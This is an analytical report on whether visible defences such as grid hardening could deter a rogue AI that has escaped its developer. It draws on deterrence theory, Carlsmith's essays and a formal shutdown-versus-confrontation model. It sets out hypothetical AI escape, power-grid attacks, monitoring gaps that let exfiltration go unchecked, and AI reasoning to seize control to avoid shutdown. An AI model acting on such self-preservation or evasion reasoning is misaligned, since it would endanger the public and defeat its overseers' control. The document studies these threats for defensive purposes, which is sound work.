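# Deterring a Rogue AI by Denial: Can Visible Defences Dissuade a System That Punishment Cannot?

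## Punishment, denial and an attacker that cannot be threatened

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. Strategists developed the theory during the Cold War, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind, and distinguish two forms. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker afterwards. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will probably fail or, in the words of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), that it will not succeed "at anything approaching an acceptable cost". The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because some AI systems may come to pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and such a system may have little to fear from punishment. It is an open question whether visible defences would dissuade it anyway, without anyone having to identify it, decide on a response or retaliate.

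Suppose an AI has copied itself out of its developer's data centre and now runs on rented servers in several countries. It is considering an attack on a regional power grid, in which it would open the breakers at a few dozen substations to black out the region, then use the confusion to spread further.

If the government relies on a threat of punishment, engineers have to work out that the blackout was an attack and not a fault, then that an AI carried it out and not a state or a criminal gang, then which AI. Officials have to decide to respond, perhaps on thin evidence and within hours. They also need a target, but the AI has no territory, and its copies are on machines that belong to other people, some in countries that may refuse to help. The AI also has to believe beforehand that the government can and will do all this, because a threat it doubts will not change its choice.

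Hardening a power grid means changing it in advance so that attacks on it are less likely to succeed. This has different requirements, and nearly all of them must be met before an attack. The utility cuts the network that controls its breakers off from the internet, fits relays that reject dangerous commands whoever sends them, and trains crews to run substations by hand. It pays for all this without knowing whether an attack will ever come, but it does not need to know who the attacker is. In an essay on controlling the options open to advanced AIs, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares oversight to a prison's guards and a more static kind of hardening to its bars. The bars work the same way on every prisoner, whether or not anyone is watching.

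Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a proposal for states to deter one another's AI projects by standing ready to sabotage them. It is meant to influence governments, which can be located and have economies and populations to protect, whereas this report is about dissuading the AI system itself.

### Snyder's distinction

The terms come from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who used both in the title of a January 1959 Princeton monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. Two years later, in *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) tried to combine deterrence and defence in a single theory. Snyder was thinking of armies in Europe. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) quotes a 1960 definition of denial as "having military forces which can block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains". Punishment meant mainly nuclear retaliation.

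Deterrence by denial is older than deterrence by punishment. Snyder (1962) observed in the review article *Deterrence, Defense, and Disengagement* that before nuclear weapons, deterrence was "more or less a function of an efficient capacity for defense". An army discouraged invasion by being able to hold the frontier. Nuclear weapons broke that link because they let a state deter an attacker even though they were nearly useless for protecting anyone once an attack had begun.

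The two kinds of deterrence also look different to the attacker. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, draws on the 1959 monograph to compare them. A defender is generally unlikely to carry out a punishment, because it is so destructive and invites retaliation in kind, while a defender who has troops in the attacker's path is very likely to use them. Punishment does far more damage if it is carried out. An attacker can estimate the losses from denial fairly easily but can hardly estimate those from punishment.

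Yamashita also reports a formula by another theorist, Alexander George, which puts the attacker's reckoning in one line. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

$$p(C + R) > (1 - p)B$$

where *p* is the probability that the defender retaliates, *C* the cost of the attack to the attacker, *R* the damage that the attacker expects to suffer, and *B* the benefit of a successful attack. It is a rough model, and Yamashita presents it as no more than that, but it shows where each kind of deterrence gets its force. Punishment relies on a very large *R* to make up for a doubtful *p*. Denial relies on *p*, which for this purpose is best read as the chance that the defences engage and hold. As *p* approaches one, the right-hand side shrinks towards nothing, and even a modest cost on the left can outweigh it.

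Snyder conceded that no perfectly sharp line separates punishment from denial. An army that stops an invasion also kills invaders, and a bombing raid launched in revenge may also wreck the supplies for the next assault. The two overlap in the grid case as well. If the intrusion fails and engineers trace it back to the AI's servers and wipe them, the wiping hurts the AI and also removes its ability to try again. Whether that counts as punishment matters, and Carlsmith offers a way to decide.

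### Deterrence is not defence

Snyder distinguished deterrence from defence, though people often use the words as near synonyms. *A Strategy of Flexible Response*, a 1972 article by Witteried, an army officer, quotes Snyder's definitions. Deterrence "works on the enemy's intentions" to make an attack less likely, while defence "reduces the enemy's capability to damage or deprive us" and so softens the consequences of an attack that comes anyway. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, draws the same contrast between fending off an assault and making someone afraid to assault you.

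In the grid case, if the AI examines the substations and leaves them alone, the hardening has deterred it. If the AI attacks anyway and the relays reject its commands, deterrence has failed but defence has succeeded. The equipment is the same in both cases, but the AI's estimate of its chances is different.

A defence can fail to deter an attack and still hold against it, as a border clash between India and China shows. India had stationed troops in difficult mountain terrain so that China could gain ground only through a battle of attrition. China attacked anyway in September 1967. According to Zilincik and Sweijs, the Chinese forces made no inroads into Indian territory and then withdrew.

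Hardening deters an attacker only to the extent that the attacker sees or expects it, so a concealed defence may stop an attack without discouraging the attacker. A convincing bluff may also deter an attack that it could never have stopped. Deterrence is much harder to measure than blocked attacks, because a failed intrusion leaves logs for an investigator to count, but an attack that an AI considered and dropped may leave no record.

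The overlap between denial and defence is a strong practical argument for choosing denial over punishment. Zilincik and Sweijs point out that the capabilities behind denial remain useful after deterrence has failed. Retaliation does not repair the damage from an attack. They add that a defender can show a defensive capability in exercises and demonstrations, whereas a willingness to punish is a state of mind and harder to convey.

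American policy in the 1950s showed the weakness of relying on punishment. In January 1954 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would depend primarily on "a great capacity to retaliate", partly because matching Communist land forces would cost too much. Witteried argues that this doctrine of Massive Retaliation paid too little attention to defence and so lacked credibility against low-level or ambiguous threats. Few people believed that the United States would start a nuclear war over a small incursion. Witteried judges that the doctrine worked reasonably well in Western Europe, where the stakes were clearly enormous. An AI's attack on a grid could easily be ambiguous, particularly if the AI made it look like an equipment failure.

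Denial includes more than barriers. Zilincik and Sweijs sort its methods by when and where the defender frustrates the attacker's power. Capability elimination comes before any attack, and in the grid case would mean finding the AI's servers and shutting them down. Operational paralysis keeps an attack already under way from reaching its target, which is roughly what the utility achieves by taking its control network off the internet. Tactical degradation happens during the engagement itself, when the relays reject a command. Strategic effect reduction comes after the damage, when crews restore power by hand and the blackout lasts an hour instead of a month. Capability elimination shares the main weakness of punishment, because the defender has to find the AI first. Isolated networks, strict relays and trained crews do not depend on finding it, so they could work against an attacker nobody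 has noticed.

### Four ways of being indifferent to punishment

In this report, a rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and acts against human control to do so. The AI in the grid case qualifies because it has escaped. A system with the same goals that is still in its developer's data centre and follows instructions has not gone rogue, though it may be considering it. Deterrence is relevant to both systems, since it aims to prevent a first attempt by the one still inside and another attempt by the one that has escaped. An attempt here means any open or covert act to seize power, resources or freedom from control, whether or not it succeeds.

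"Indifferent to punishment" has at least four meanings when people apply it to an AI, and they have different consequences. Writers on terrorism have been through a similar argument. Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* lists three reasons people give for thinking that terrorists cannot be deterred: they are irrational, they are willing to die, and they have no return address. These reasons are distinct, since a group without a return address may greatly fear retaliation, and a bomber who is willing to die may plan carefully. An attacker so irrational that it does not weigh its chances cannot be deterred by denial or punishment. Whether AI systems weigh their chances is an empirical question for a later section.

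An AI may be impossible to threaten because nobody can identify it. In George's formula, the attacker then estimates *p*, the probability of retaliation, as close to zero, so the severity of the retaliation hardly matters. The AI might care a great deal about being hunted down but not expect it. Zilincik and Sweijs list limited transparency, which makes attribution hard, among the conditions that strain punishment but leave denial unaffected.

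An AI may also be hard to threaten because it has copies, so that no single loss hurts it much. Wiping one server leaves the same goals running on a dozen others. To punish such a system, the defenders would have to find most of the copies at about the same time. A failed attack on the grid, by contrast, is a failure for every copy, because the utility has now seen the method and can close the gap and warn its neighbours. Copies make it easier to try again, which weakens denial somewhat, and an attacker that could retry forever without losing anything would have little reason to hold back. But a real attempt usually loses the attacker something, if only the secrecy of its technique.

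A third possibility is that the AI does not mind what anyone does to it, because it has no fear of deletion and no capacity for pain, or none that affects its decisions. It is the counterpart of an attacker who is willing to die, and here *R* falls to zero. But a person who will die to bring down a building does not usually want to die at a locked gate with the building still standing. Similarly, an AI that is not attached to its own survival can still have aims that a failed attack may set back. It may even have a reason to avoid deletion, since a deleted system cannot pursue anything, so complete indifference may be rarer than it first appears.

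In each of these cases, the AI does not care about the penalty or does not expect one, but it does care whether the attack works, which is all that denial depends on.

Threatening punishment works even less well on an AI that expects the same treatment whatever it does. It may believe, for example, that its developer will find its hidden goals within months and retrain it, or will delete it when the next model is ready. Schelling argues that to coerce anyone, violence has to be "avoidable by accommodation". A threat gives the AI no reason to behave well if good behaviour brings the same end as bad.

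Denial is also less effective against an AI that has little to lose. An AI that makes an attempt gives up its peaceful alternative, the best outcome it expects if it makes no attempt now, including the chance to try later. If it expects to be deleted whatever it does, that alternative is worth almost nothing, so a failed attack leaves it hardly worse off than waiting would have done. A two per cent chance of success is then better than no chance. Hardening can lower the two per cent to one, but the attempt remains worthwhile unless the odds fall below the break-even chance, the probability of success above which an attempt is worth more to the AI than its peaceful alternative. For an AI with nothing to lose, the break-even chance is close to zero. Carlsmith makes the related point that agents in general often have the strongest incentives to violence when their cooperative options are at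 their most oppressive. The natural remedy is to improve those options, for instance by paying AIs to cooperate, which has little to do with either denial or punishment.

### The case against threatening AIs that could be threatened

Some AIs will not be indifferent in any of these ways. Threats might work very well on an early system that runs in one place, under close watch, and has strong preferences about its own future. Carlsmith still argues, for both moral and prudential reasons, that people should be very wary of making such threats.

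The moral argument starts from the possibility that AIs are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Carlsmith expects that many will be, in one way or another. Developers would be creating such beings, shaping their motives and restricting their options to serve human values, which is concerning even without threats. Punishing an AI as well looks especially disturbing if it has no fair way to refuse to take part in the project. Carlsmith holds that any punishment should at least meet the standards people apply to one another. It should be limited, humane and proportionate, and should take account of the offender's circumstances and state of mind, even where something harsher would deter better. Carlsmith suspects that even these standards are too low, given the record of human criminal justice.

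The prudential argument holds even if AIs are not moral patients. Making a credible threat means committing to make things worse by another agent's lights when doing so will serve no other purpose. Carlsmith considers threats between powerful agents about the worst way the future could go wrong, because carrying them out can destroy enormous amounts of what everyone involved, including humans, values. Carlsmith therefore thinks a sensible civilisation would avoid being the first to bring threats into its dealings with AIs, and would follow something like the golden rule in the hope that others reciprocate. Carlsmith admits that the game theory gets complicated.

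Human societies routinely threaten punishment, such as fines for burglary, without setting off a spiral of destruction. The prudential argument is strongest against extreme threats between parties of comparable power, and weaker against mild, proportionate penalties under settled law. But a mild penalty is also the least likely to deter a system that stands to gain control over its own future. A threat large enough to deter such a system would tend to be the kind Carlsmith fears.

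An AI may dislike many things that people do to it, but Carlsmith does not treat all of them as threats. Under a test that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden, an act is a threat when the only or main reason for doing it is that the AI does not want it done, and the person doing it hopes to influence the AI's incentives that way. Retraining a model after bad behaviour need not be a threat, because the developer wants a model that behaves better and would retrain it whether or not it objected. Promising to ruin something the AI values, when the ruin would serve no other purpose, is plainly a threat.

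Most hardening passes this test easily. A utility isolates its control network to keep the power on, and would do so even if no AI cared. But Carlsmith notes that defenders might block an AI's routes selectively, so that every route left open involves something the AI hates, such as lying, if it is averse to that. This restricts the AI's options, but it may also raise some of the same ethical worries as deterrence by punishment.

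By Carlsmith's standard, engineers who trace a failed intrusion and wipe the servers behind it have not threatened anyone either, because they do it to prevent the next attack and would do it even if the AI did not mind. An AI that foresees the wiping still has to count it among the losses from failure, along with the exposed method and the alerted public. A failed attempt can therefore leave an AI much worse off even where people have renounced all threats.

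## When a low chance of success makes an attempt not worth making

Whether such losses would hold an AI back depends on what it stands to gain and on what it would have if it did nothing. Let *S* be the value to the AI of a successful attempt, *F* the value of a failed one, *W* the value of its peaceful alternative, and *c* the cost of trying, which it pays whether or not the attempt works. Let *q* be its chance of success. Making the attempt is then worth

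$$qS + (1 - q)F - c$$

to the AI, and leaving things alone is worth *W*. The attempt is the better choice only if

$$q > \frac{W - F + c}{S - F}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of success. Its numerator is what the AI loses by trying and failing, compared with never trying. Its denominator is the difference in value to the AI between success and failure. The more the AI would lose by failing, relative to what it could gain by succeeding, the higher its chance of success must be for an attempt to be worth making.

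People who disagree about whether visible defences would dissuade a rogue AI can all accept this rule. They disagree about which numbers to put into it and whether real AI systems follow anything like it.

For the AI on its rented servers, *W* might be another year of running unnoticed. *S* is what it could do after spreading during the confusion of a blackout. *F* is its position once the relays have rejected its commands and engineers have started looking for the source. The cost *c* covers the money and computing time spent scouting the substations, and any stolen passwords that stop working once used.

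Punishment works by lowering *F*. Suppose that success is worth 100, that failure and the peaceful alternative are both worth nothing, and that trying has no downside of its own, so the break-even chance is zero. The government threatens a harm that the AI values at −100. If the AI is certain that this will follow a failed attack, *F* falls to −100 and the break-even chance rises to 50 per cent. If it sees only one chance in ten that anyone will identify it and respond, *F* falls to −10 and the break-even chance is about 9 per cent. If it does not mind what people do to it, *F* stays at zero and the threat has no effect.

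Denial mostly leaves the break-even chance unchanged and lowers *q* below it. When the utility takes its control network off the internet, the AI's chance of opening the breakers might drop from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. Denial can also raise *c*, for instance if the only way left in is to bribe a technician, who may take the money and do nothing.

The split is not perfectly clean, because exposure after a failed intrusion also lowers *F*. But if the intrusion passes for a routine fault, the AI is back where it started, so *F* equals *W* and only *c* counts against the attempt.

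### Four AIs with different amounts to lose

The break-even chance depends only on *c* and on where *W* lies between *F* and *S*, so the two ends of the scale can be any convenient numbers. With *F* = 0 and *S* = 100, the break-even chance in per cent is *W* + *c*. A peaceful alternative worth 0 on this scale is no better for the AI than a failed attempt, though it may still be tolerable. An AI that is risk-averse in resources would place a safe but modest share of resources well up the scale, which raises its break-even chance.

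| The AI's situation | *W* | *c* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure leaves it no worse off, and trying is free | 0 | 0 | Anything above zero |
| Failure leaves it no worse off, but trying has a small cost | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| It has a tolerable position that it would lose by failing | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| It has a 50% chance of surviving to a later attempt that would succeed 60% of the time | 30 | 0 | 30% |

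An AI that expects deletion whatever it does belongs in the first row. Even one chance in a million is worth 0.0001 to it, so defences can never dissuade it, even if they defeat it almost every time.

A small cost changes that in principle. If trying costs half a per cent of what success is worth, the AI gives up once its chance of success drops below one in 200. Defenders would find it hard to push the chance that low, and the AI's estimates may be too rough for the threshold to matter, since it would have to tell a 0.3 per cent chance from a 0.7 per cent one. The cost may also be smaller than half a per cent, because renting some servers is unlikely to cost nearly that much relative to the value of lasting freedom from human control.

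The defenders' task is much easier if the AI's peaceful alternative is worth 20, perhaps because its developer keeps it running and lets it pursue some of its own aims. Hardening that cuts its chance of success from 25 per cent to 15 is then enough to dissuade it, because the attempt is worth 15 and staying put is worth 20. The AI can misjudge its odds by a few points and still reach the same decision.

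The last AI in the table values peace only as a way to reach a better opportunity. It has a 50 per cent chance of lasting until then and a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if it does, so its overall chance is 30 per cent and waiting is worth 30. Defences that hold its present chance of success below 30 per cent will dissuade it today, but they only postpone the attempt. Whether it waits also depends on what it expects of future defences. If it comes to believe that the later attempt would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 10, and it will act now if its present chance is above 10 per cent.

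### The same reckoning for states and employees

Snyder had described this kind of calculation for states. Deterrence works by changing what a challenger expects from aggression, until it expects to lose more than it would gain.

George's formula, which Yamashita uses to compare denial with punishment, becomes the rule above with a little rearranging. If *q* is the attacker's chance of success, so that *q* = 1 − *p*, the formula predicts deterrence when

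$$q < \frac{C + R}{B + C + R}$$

This formula has no separate term for the peaceful alternative, because the benefit *B* and the losses *C* and *R* are all measured as changes from the attacker's present position. For the AI with a peaceful alternative worth 20, success is a gain of 80 and failure a loss of 20, and the formula gives the same 20 per cent. (Unlike the rule, it counts the cost of attacking only when the defender responds.) Omitting the term was harmless in the Cold War, because the Soviet Union plainly had cities and an army to lose. With an AI, it is better to state *W* openly, because whether the AI has anything to lose is part of the dispute.

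Snyder also argued that a defender should minimise the cost of its preparations plus the expected damage from an attack, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Each unit of money should therefore go wherever it most reduces the expected damage, by making an attack either less likely or less destructive.

Suppose a defender does not know which of the four AIs in the table it faces. The AI's best chance of success is 40 per cent, so any of the four would attack. Cutting that chance to 25 per cent dissuades only the AI that is waiting for a better opportunity. Cutting it to 15 per cent also dissuades the one with a tolerable position. Cutting it further, to 1 per cent, dissuades none of the others, although it stops many more of the attacks that still come. Hardening therefore adds defensive value steadily but deterrent value only in jumps. A defender who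 considered only deterrence might stop at 15 per cent and remain badly exposed to an AI with nothing to lose.

Carlsmith describes the same choice without equations. An AI compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option, and its choice depends on four attitudes. Satisfaction is how good it finds the non-rogue option, which corresponds to *W*. Ambition is how much it wants the power it would end up with if the rogue option succeeded, or *S*. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails, which determines *F*. Inhibition is its reluctance to do what success would require, such as lying or stealing. Most of this reluctance belongs in *c*, because an AI that has to lie early in its plan has told the lie whether or not the plan works.

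Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50 per cent chance of getting away with roughly $10 million, but she would have to spend the rest of her life in another country under a false name. To add invented numbers to the example, suppose getting caught is worth 0 to her, getting away with the money is worth 100, and her dislike of stealing subtracts 10 from the value of trying. The theft is then worth 40, and she stays honest if her ordinary life is worth more than that. If the company tightens its payment system until her chance is 20 per cent, the theft is worth only 10, and she would have to be very unhappy at work to try it.

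Carlsmith points out that some of her failures would be mild, since she might fail to break in without anyone noticing. *F* is therefore an average over all the ways of failing. Suppose her ordinary life is worth 60. If three in four failures go unnoticed and leave that life intact, the average failure is worth 45. At even odds, the attempted theft is worth 62.5, so she now prefers it to honesty. The company could change her mind by noticing more of the failed attempts, even if its system became no harder to break into.

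Carlsmith's list of ways to shape an AI's options covers every term in the rule. Developers can close off rogue options or lower their chance of success, which is denial. They can improve the best non-rogue option, make success less rewarding, or make any rogue plan require more of what the AI is reluctant to do. They can also make failure worse, though Carlsmith urges great care with that. Training can also change these terms, by making an AI less ambitious, more inhibited or more content with its situation. Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI alignment concentrate too much on extremes, either an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or defences that would hold against the worst possible motives. Societies, by comparison, prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

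Carlsmith assumes that the AI thinks about how likely different outcomes are and gives the likelier ones more weight, but not that it calculates expected values or even has consistent preferences. For such a system, the break-even chance is probably more of a rough range than an exact figure. The AI must also be able to make and carry out a plan, consider going rogue, and care about results far enough ahead to use what it gains. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computing power useful in principle but have no time to steal it.

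When success is nearly certain, so that *q* is close to one, *F* hardly matters and the AI acts whenever *S* − *c* exceeds *W*. According to Carlsmith, much of the classic writing on AI risk concerns this situation, in which a superintelligent system could take over the world very easily and by many routes. The argument for expecting a takeover is then short, because control of the world would be at least somewhat useful for a very wide range of goals. When success is uncertain, that usefulness is not enough, because an AI that recognises it may still judge the attempt a bad bet.

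### An AI that expects shutdown is harder to dissuade

A recent formal model shows how much depends on that uncertainty. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested AI would do better to seize control than to cooperate. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps running. It values later rewards a little less than earlier ones, according to a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step from now counts for 99 per cent of a reward today. As long as the AI cooperates, there is a fixed risk at each step, *d*, that people will shut it down for good. Cooperation is therefore worth

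$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1 - d)}$$

The AI can instead confront people. It then pays a one-off cost *C*, forgoes its reward for the current step, and runs forever afterwards with no risk of shutdown. Confrontation is worth

$$\frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma} - C$$

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per step, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation 99, before subtracting any loss from confronting. The AI gains by confronting unless that loss exceeds 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. With no such loss and the same shutdown risk, only an AI with a discount factor above about 0.91 would confront, because a less patient one cares too little about the future it would secure. Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will confront people by default.

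But Saklakov explicitly assumes that a confrontation always succeeds, which leaves no room for deterrence by denial. Only *C* can hold the AI back, whether it reflects the practical drawbacks of confrontation or, in an aligned AI, an enormous aversion to harming people.

It is easy to add a chance of failure. The extension that follows is this report's own arithmetic and not Saklakov's. Suppose that a confrontation succeeds with probability *q*, that a failed one is worth nothing, and that trying is free. The break-even chance is then the value of cooperation divided by the value of a successful confrontation:

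$$\frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma\,(1 - \gamma(1 - d))}$$

With the discount factor at 0.99, it falls steeply as the risk of shutdown rises.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2% |

An AI that faces a 1 per cent risk will act only if it is at least slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. At a 10 per cent risk, it will act on a one in ten chance of success. Its goals and patience are the same in both cases, but it has less to lose at the higher risk.

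These percentages depend heavily on the value the model assigns to success. Saklakov's AI earns the same reward per step after taking control as before, so it gains only safety from shutdown. A real system might also want the resources that come with control. If each step of freedom were worth ten times as much as a step of cooperation, the break-even chance would be about 5 per cent at a shutdown risk of 1 per cent, and just under 1 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. Deterring a very ambitious AI would therefore require a much lower chance of success than the table gives.

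The table errs in the other direction for an AI that expects to grow stronger. In Saklakov's model, success is certain and the loss from confrontation is fixed, so the AI gains nothing by waiting and the choice is effectively now or never. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if delay improved the AI's chances. Suppose the AI expects its chance of success to reach 80 per cent in ten steps. At a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per step, cooperating until then and then confronting is worth about 74, and the AI would need a 75 per cent chance to prefer acting today. At a risk of 10 per cent, it would need only about 32 per cent, because it will probably be shut down before the ten steps are over.

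The risk of shutdown weakens deterrence when an AI faces it even while cooperating. Shutdown after a failed attempt is already in the figures, since it is the reason that failure is worth nothing. Shutting systems down only when they attempt something dangerous therefore doesn't reduce the value of cooperation, but also switching them off on vague suspicion or retiring every model on a schedule does, at least for an AI that cares about its own continued operation.

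Saklakov also considers the response of a human authority, which can either trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI loses nothing by confronting people, no stable peace exists, because the authority can foresee the attack and will want to shut the AI down before it happens. Adding a chance of failure to the model makes peace possible, even with an AI that has no aversion to harming people. As long as the AI's chance of success stays below break-even, confronting people would leave it worse off on average, so the authority can leave it running.

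That peace is fragile because the AI's choice depends on how it expects the authority to behave. Saklakov observes that an AI has more reason to confront people if it thinks they are about to shut it down. Suppose defences hold its chance of success at 40 per cent. At a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per step, confrontation would leave it about 11 worse off than cooperation. If an alarm then makes the authority nervous and the risk rises to 10 per cent, confrontation would leave it about 30 better off, even though the defences are as strong as before.

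## The case that visible defences dissuade on their own

On the optimistic view of denial, an AI that can see good defences will not attack, even if nobody knows the AI exists. An AI that could take over a power grid must be able to predict how a substation will respond to its commands, so it can also predict that a hardened substation will reject them. Carlsmith generally assumes that advanced AIs will have highly accurate beliefs about the world. This often makes developers' work harder, because such an AI may see through a test that offers it a fake chance to escape. But when people want an AI to believe something true, Carlsmith notes, "the truth of the matter is on your side". Carlsmith makes this point about promises to reward AIs for cooperating, but it applies equally to a relay that really does reject dangerous commands.

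The argument also assumes that the AI cares about results. Such an AI has no reason to send the commands if it expects the relays to hold, whether or not it fears deletion.

Defences that are already in place avoid the gaps and delays of monitoring. A relay, for example, checks every command as it arrives, whoever sent it. By contrast, Carlsmith describes an AI that can copy itself out of its developer's data centre in five actions, while reviewers check only one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999 to the fifth power, or 99.5 per cent. Even if a monitor flags one of the actions, the person who has to confirm the alarm may not be at work until the next morning.

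The last step of the argument is that an AI facing poor odds will do something else, such as the work its developer gave it. This requires the odds to be below the AI's break-even chance of success, and no realistic defence can push them that low for an AI that loses nothing by trying. The optimistic view therefore works best if such AIs are rare, or if an AI nearly always loses something by making an attempt.

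### Hardening the wider world

Developers can harden the data centre where an AI runs, but an AI that escapes will face everyone else's defences. Carlsmith's examples of hardening the broader world include better cybersecurity and biosecurity, protecting critical infrastructure from unauthorised access, and making people more resistant to manipulation by AI. Governments could also get better at detecting rogue AIs and coordinating a response. Carlsmith also suggests "eating the free energy", which means filling the economy and public debate with enough competent, benign actors that a rogue AI cannot easily outdo them. For instance, if honest companies have already used AI to find and fix most software flaws, a rogue AI has fewer left to exploit.

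In the earlier notes *Option control*, Carlsmith describes an ideal in which no option gives an AI a non-trivial chance of takeover. Its motives would then no longer matter for takeover, though they would still matter for other things. In the later essay, Carlsmith argues that hardening is worthwhile even short of this ideal, because success "isn't all or nothing" and making it harder for an AI to go rogue can still change its incentives.

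Several imperfect defences can together dissuade an AI that would probably get past any one of them. Suppose an attack on the grid takes five steps and the AI has a 90 per cent chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is 59 per cent. If utilities cut the chance at each step to 60 per cent, its overall chance falls to about 8 per cent. That is enough to dissuade an AI that needs at least a 20 per cent chance of success for the attack to be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the AI has no easier target.

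Carlsmith doubts that people could harden the world against a superintelligence without trusted help from superhuman AIs, because a superintelligence might use strategies no human could foresee. Carlsmith is more hopeful about earlier systems, and describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs can greatly improve humanity's competence but cannot disempower humanity, given its countermeasures. Better countermeasures bring more capable AIs into that range, and those AIs can help harden the world further. The view that visible defences dissuade on their own is most convincing for this period, when AIs can plan well but cannot yet overwhelm most defences.

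### Attackers who are willing to die

Nobody has yet seen a rogue AI abandon an attack on society because the defences looked too strong, so supporters of deterrence by denial rely on human precedents. The closest is probably the terrorist who is willing to die but wants the attack to succeed.

After September 2001, many analysts thought that terrorists willing to die could not be deterred. *Global Counterterrorism*, a 2008 conference paper by the political scientist Alex Wilner, quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria: "How do you deter someone who is willing, indeed eager, to die?" Suicide attacks were becoming more common. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva count 41 in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 from 2000 to 2003.

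Trager replies that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that advance them. They need not be fully rational for deterrence to work, as long as costs and benefits have enough influence on their decisions. Someone who would die in an attack that was certain to succeed may still be unwilling to start on a plan that could come to nothing. Preparing the September 11 attacks took about five years, during which the plotters had to raise money, get visas, learn to fly and choose targets. Success is most doubtful at the start of such a process, so a modest obstacle may be enough to stop it there. (Trager uses this point mainly to argue for threatening punishment early, but doubt about success helps denial too.)

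Trager sorts groups into four types by how strongly they put political goals ahead of things like life and liberty, and by whether the state could accept any of those goals. Punishment works best on the less committed groups. A state may still be able to restrain a highly committed group by threatening its political aims, for instance by intervening in a local conflict the group cares about. Trager thinks no threat will work if such a group's aims are also the exact opposite of the state's, but argues that denial could work against all four types. Fortified embassies and reinforced cockpit doors reduce what any group can achieve through terrorism, however little it cares about punishment.

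The main evidence that visible defences dissuade attackers on their own is the 1998 bombing of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The attackers chose them partly because they considered American sites in Africa easier targets than the better-protected ones in the Middle East. Trager concludes that the hardened buildings had put the attackers off, and that terrorists would probably attack more if they could easily reach more valuable targets. Some analysts drew almost the opposite conclusion, that hardening is futile.

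The bombings show that people willing to kill and die for a cause pay attention to defences, but not that hardening reduced the total number of attacks, since these attackers struck elsewhere. The detailed case study in Trager's article, on armed groups in the southern Philippines, is about threats to a group's political aims and offers little evidence about hardening.

Other work on terrorism has a similar gap. Wilner's *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015) argues that states can deter organisations that value their political objectives above their members' lives. But a prominent part of its evidence comes from targeted killings of the Taliban in Afghanistan, which are much closer to punishment than to denial. A reviewer of *Deterring Terrorism: Theory and Practice*, which Wilner edited with Andreas Wenger, thought its most important theoretical observation was that the emphasis should move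 from punishment to denial. That recommendation is about theory and does not settle how well denial works in practice.

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, adds that the public can contribute to denial by tolerating inconveniences such as extra airport screening and by being resilient. An attacker gains less from attacking a society that recovers quickly. In the grid case, crews who can restore power within an hour reduce *S*, the value of a successful attack, even if the AI's chance of opening the breakers stays the same.

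An AI may respond to defences differently from a terrorist. Zilincik and Sweijs argue that denial affects people through emotions, including despondency, resignation, fear and disappointment. A group that has failed repeatedly may give up even though its next attack has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Only its estimate of the odds would deter an AI without such emotions. But a failed bombing can still frighten people and bring a group publicity, whereas an AI that wants more servers gains little from a failed intrusion. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

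### Making populations hard to infect

Denial has also been proposed as a way to deal with biological weapons. In August 2019 Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, and the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research organisation, held a workshop on making bioweapons obsolete. Parthemore and Weber, two members of the Council, later set out the idea in detail in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (2021). They want to make large biological attacks "so ineffective as to be futile", so that governments lose interest in using or even developing such weapons.

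Under the plan, laboratories would first sequence the genes of microbes in places such as the wastewater of cities and military bases, to identify dangerous ones before many people fell ill. Companies would then quickly produce tests, treatments and vaccines. An attacker who expects this response should expect few casualties. As with the relays, most of the system works the same way no matter who released the pathogen, or whether anyone did.

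The difficulty of attributing attacks is one reason to prefer denial to threats. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* warns that biological attacks are harder to attribute than nuclear ones, which makes nuclear retaliation a poor answer to them. Parthemore (2021), in *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons*, urged the American government to formally adopt plans for denial and declare that its nuclear weapons exist only to deal with nuclear attacks.

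Parthemore and Weber mainly offer evidence that the technology is ready. South Korea developed a COVID-19 test in two weeks. One vaccine candidate reached clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more. They also give examples of governments that had dissuasion in mind. Between 2011 and 2015 the United States and South Korea held exercises called Able Response, partly to make North Korea doubt that a biological attack would be worthwhile. The United States had earlier developed vaccines against smallpox and anthrax, knowing that the Soviet Union had experimented with both as weapons.

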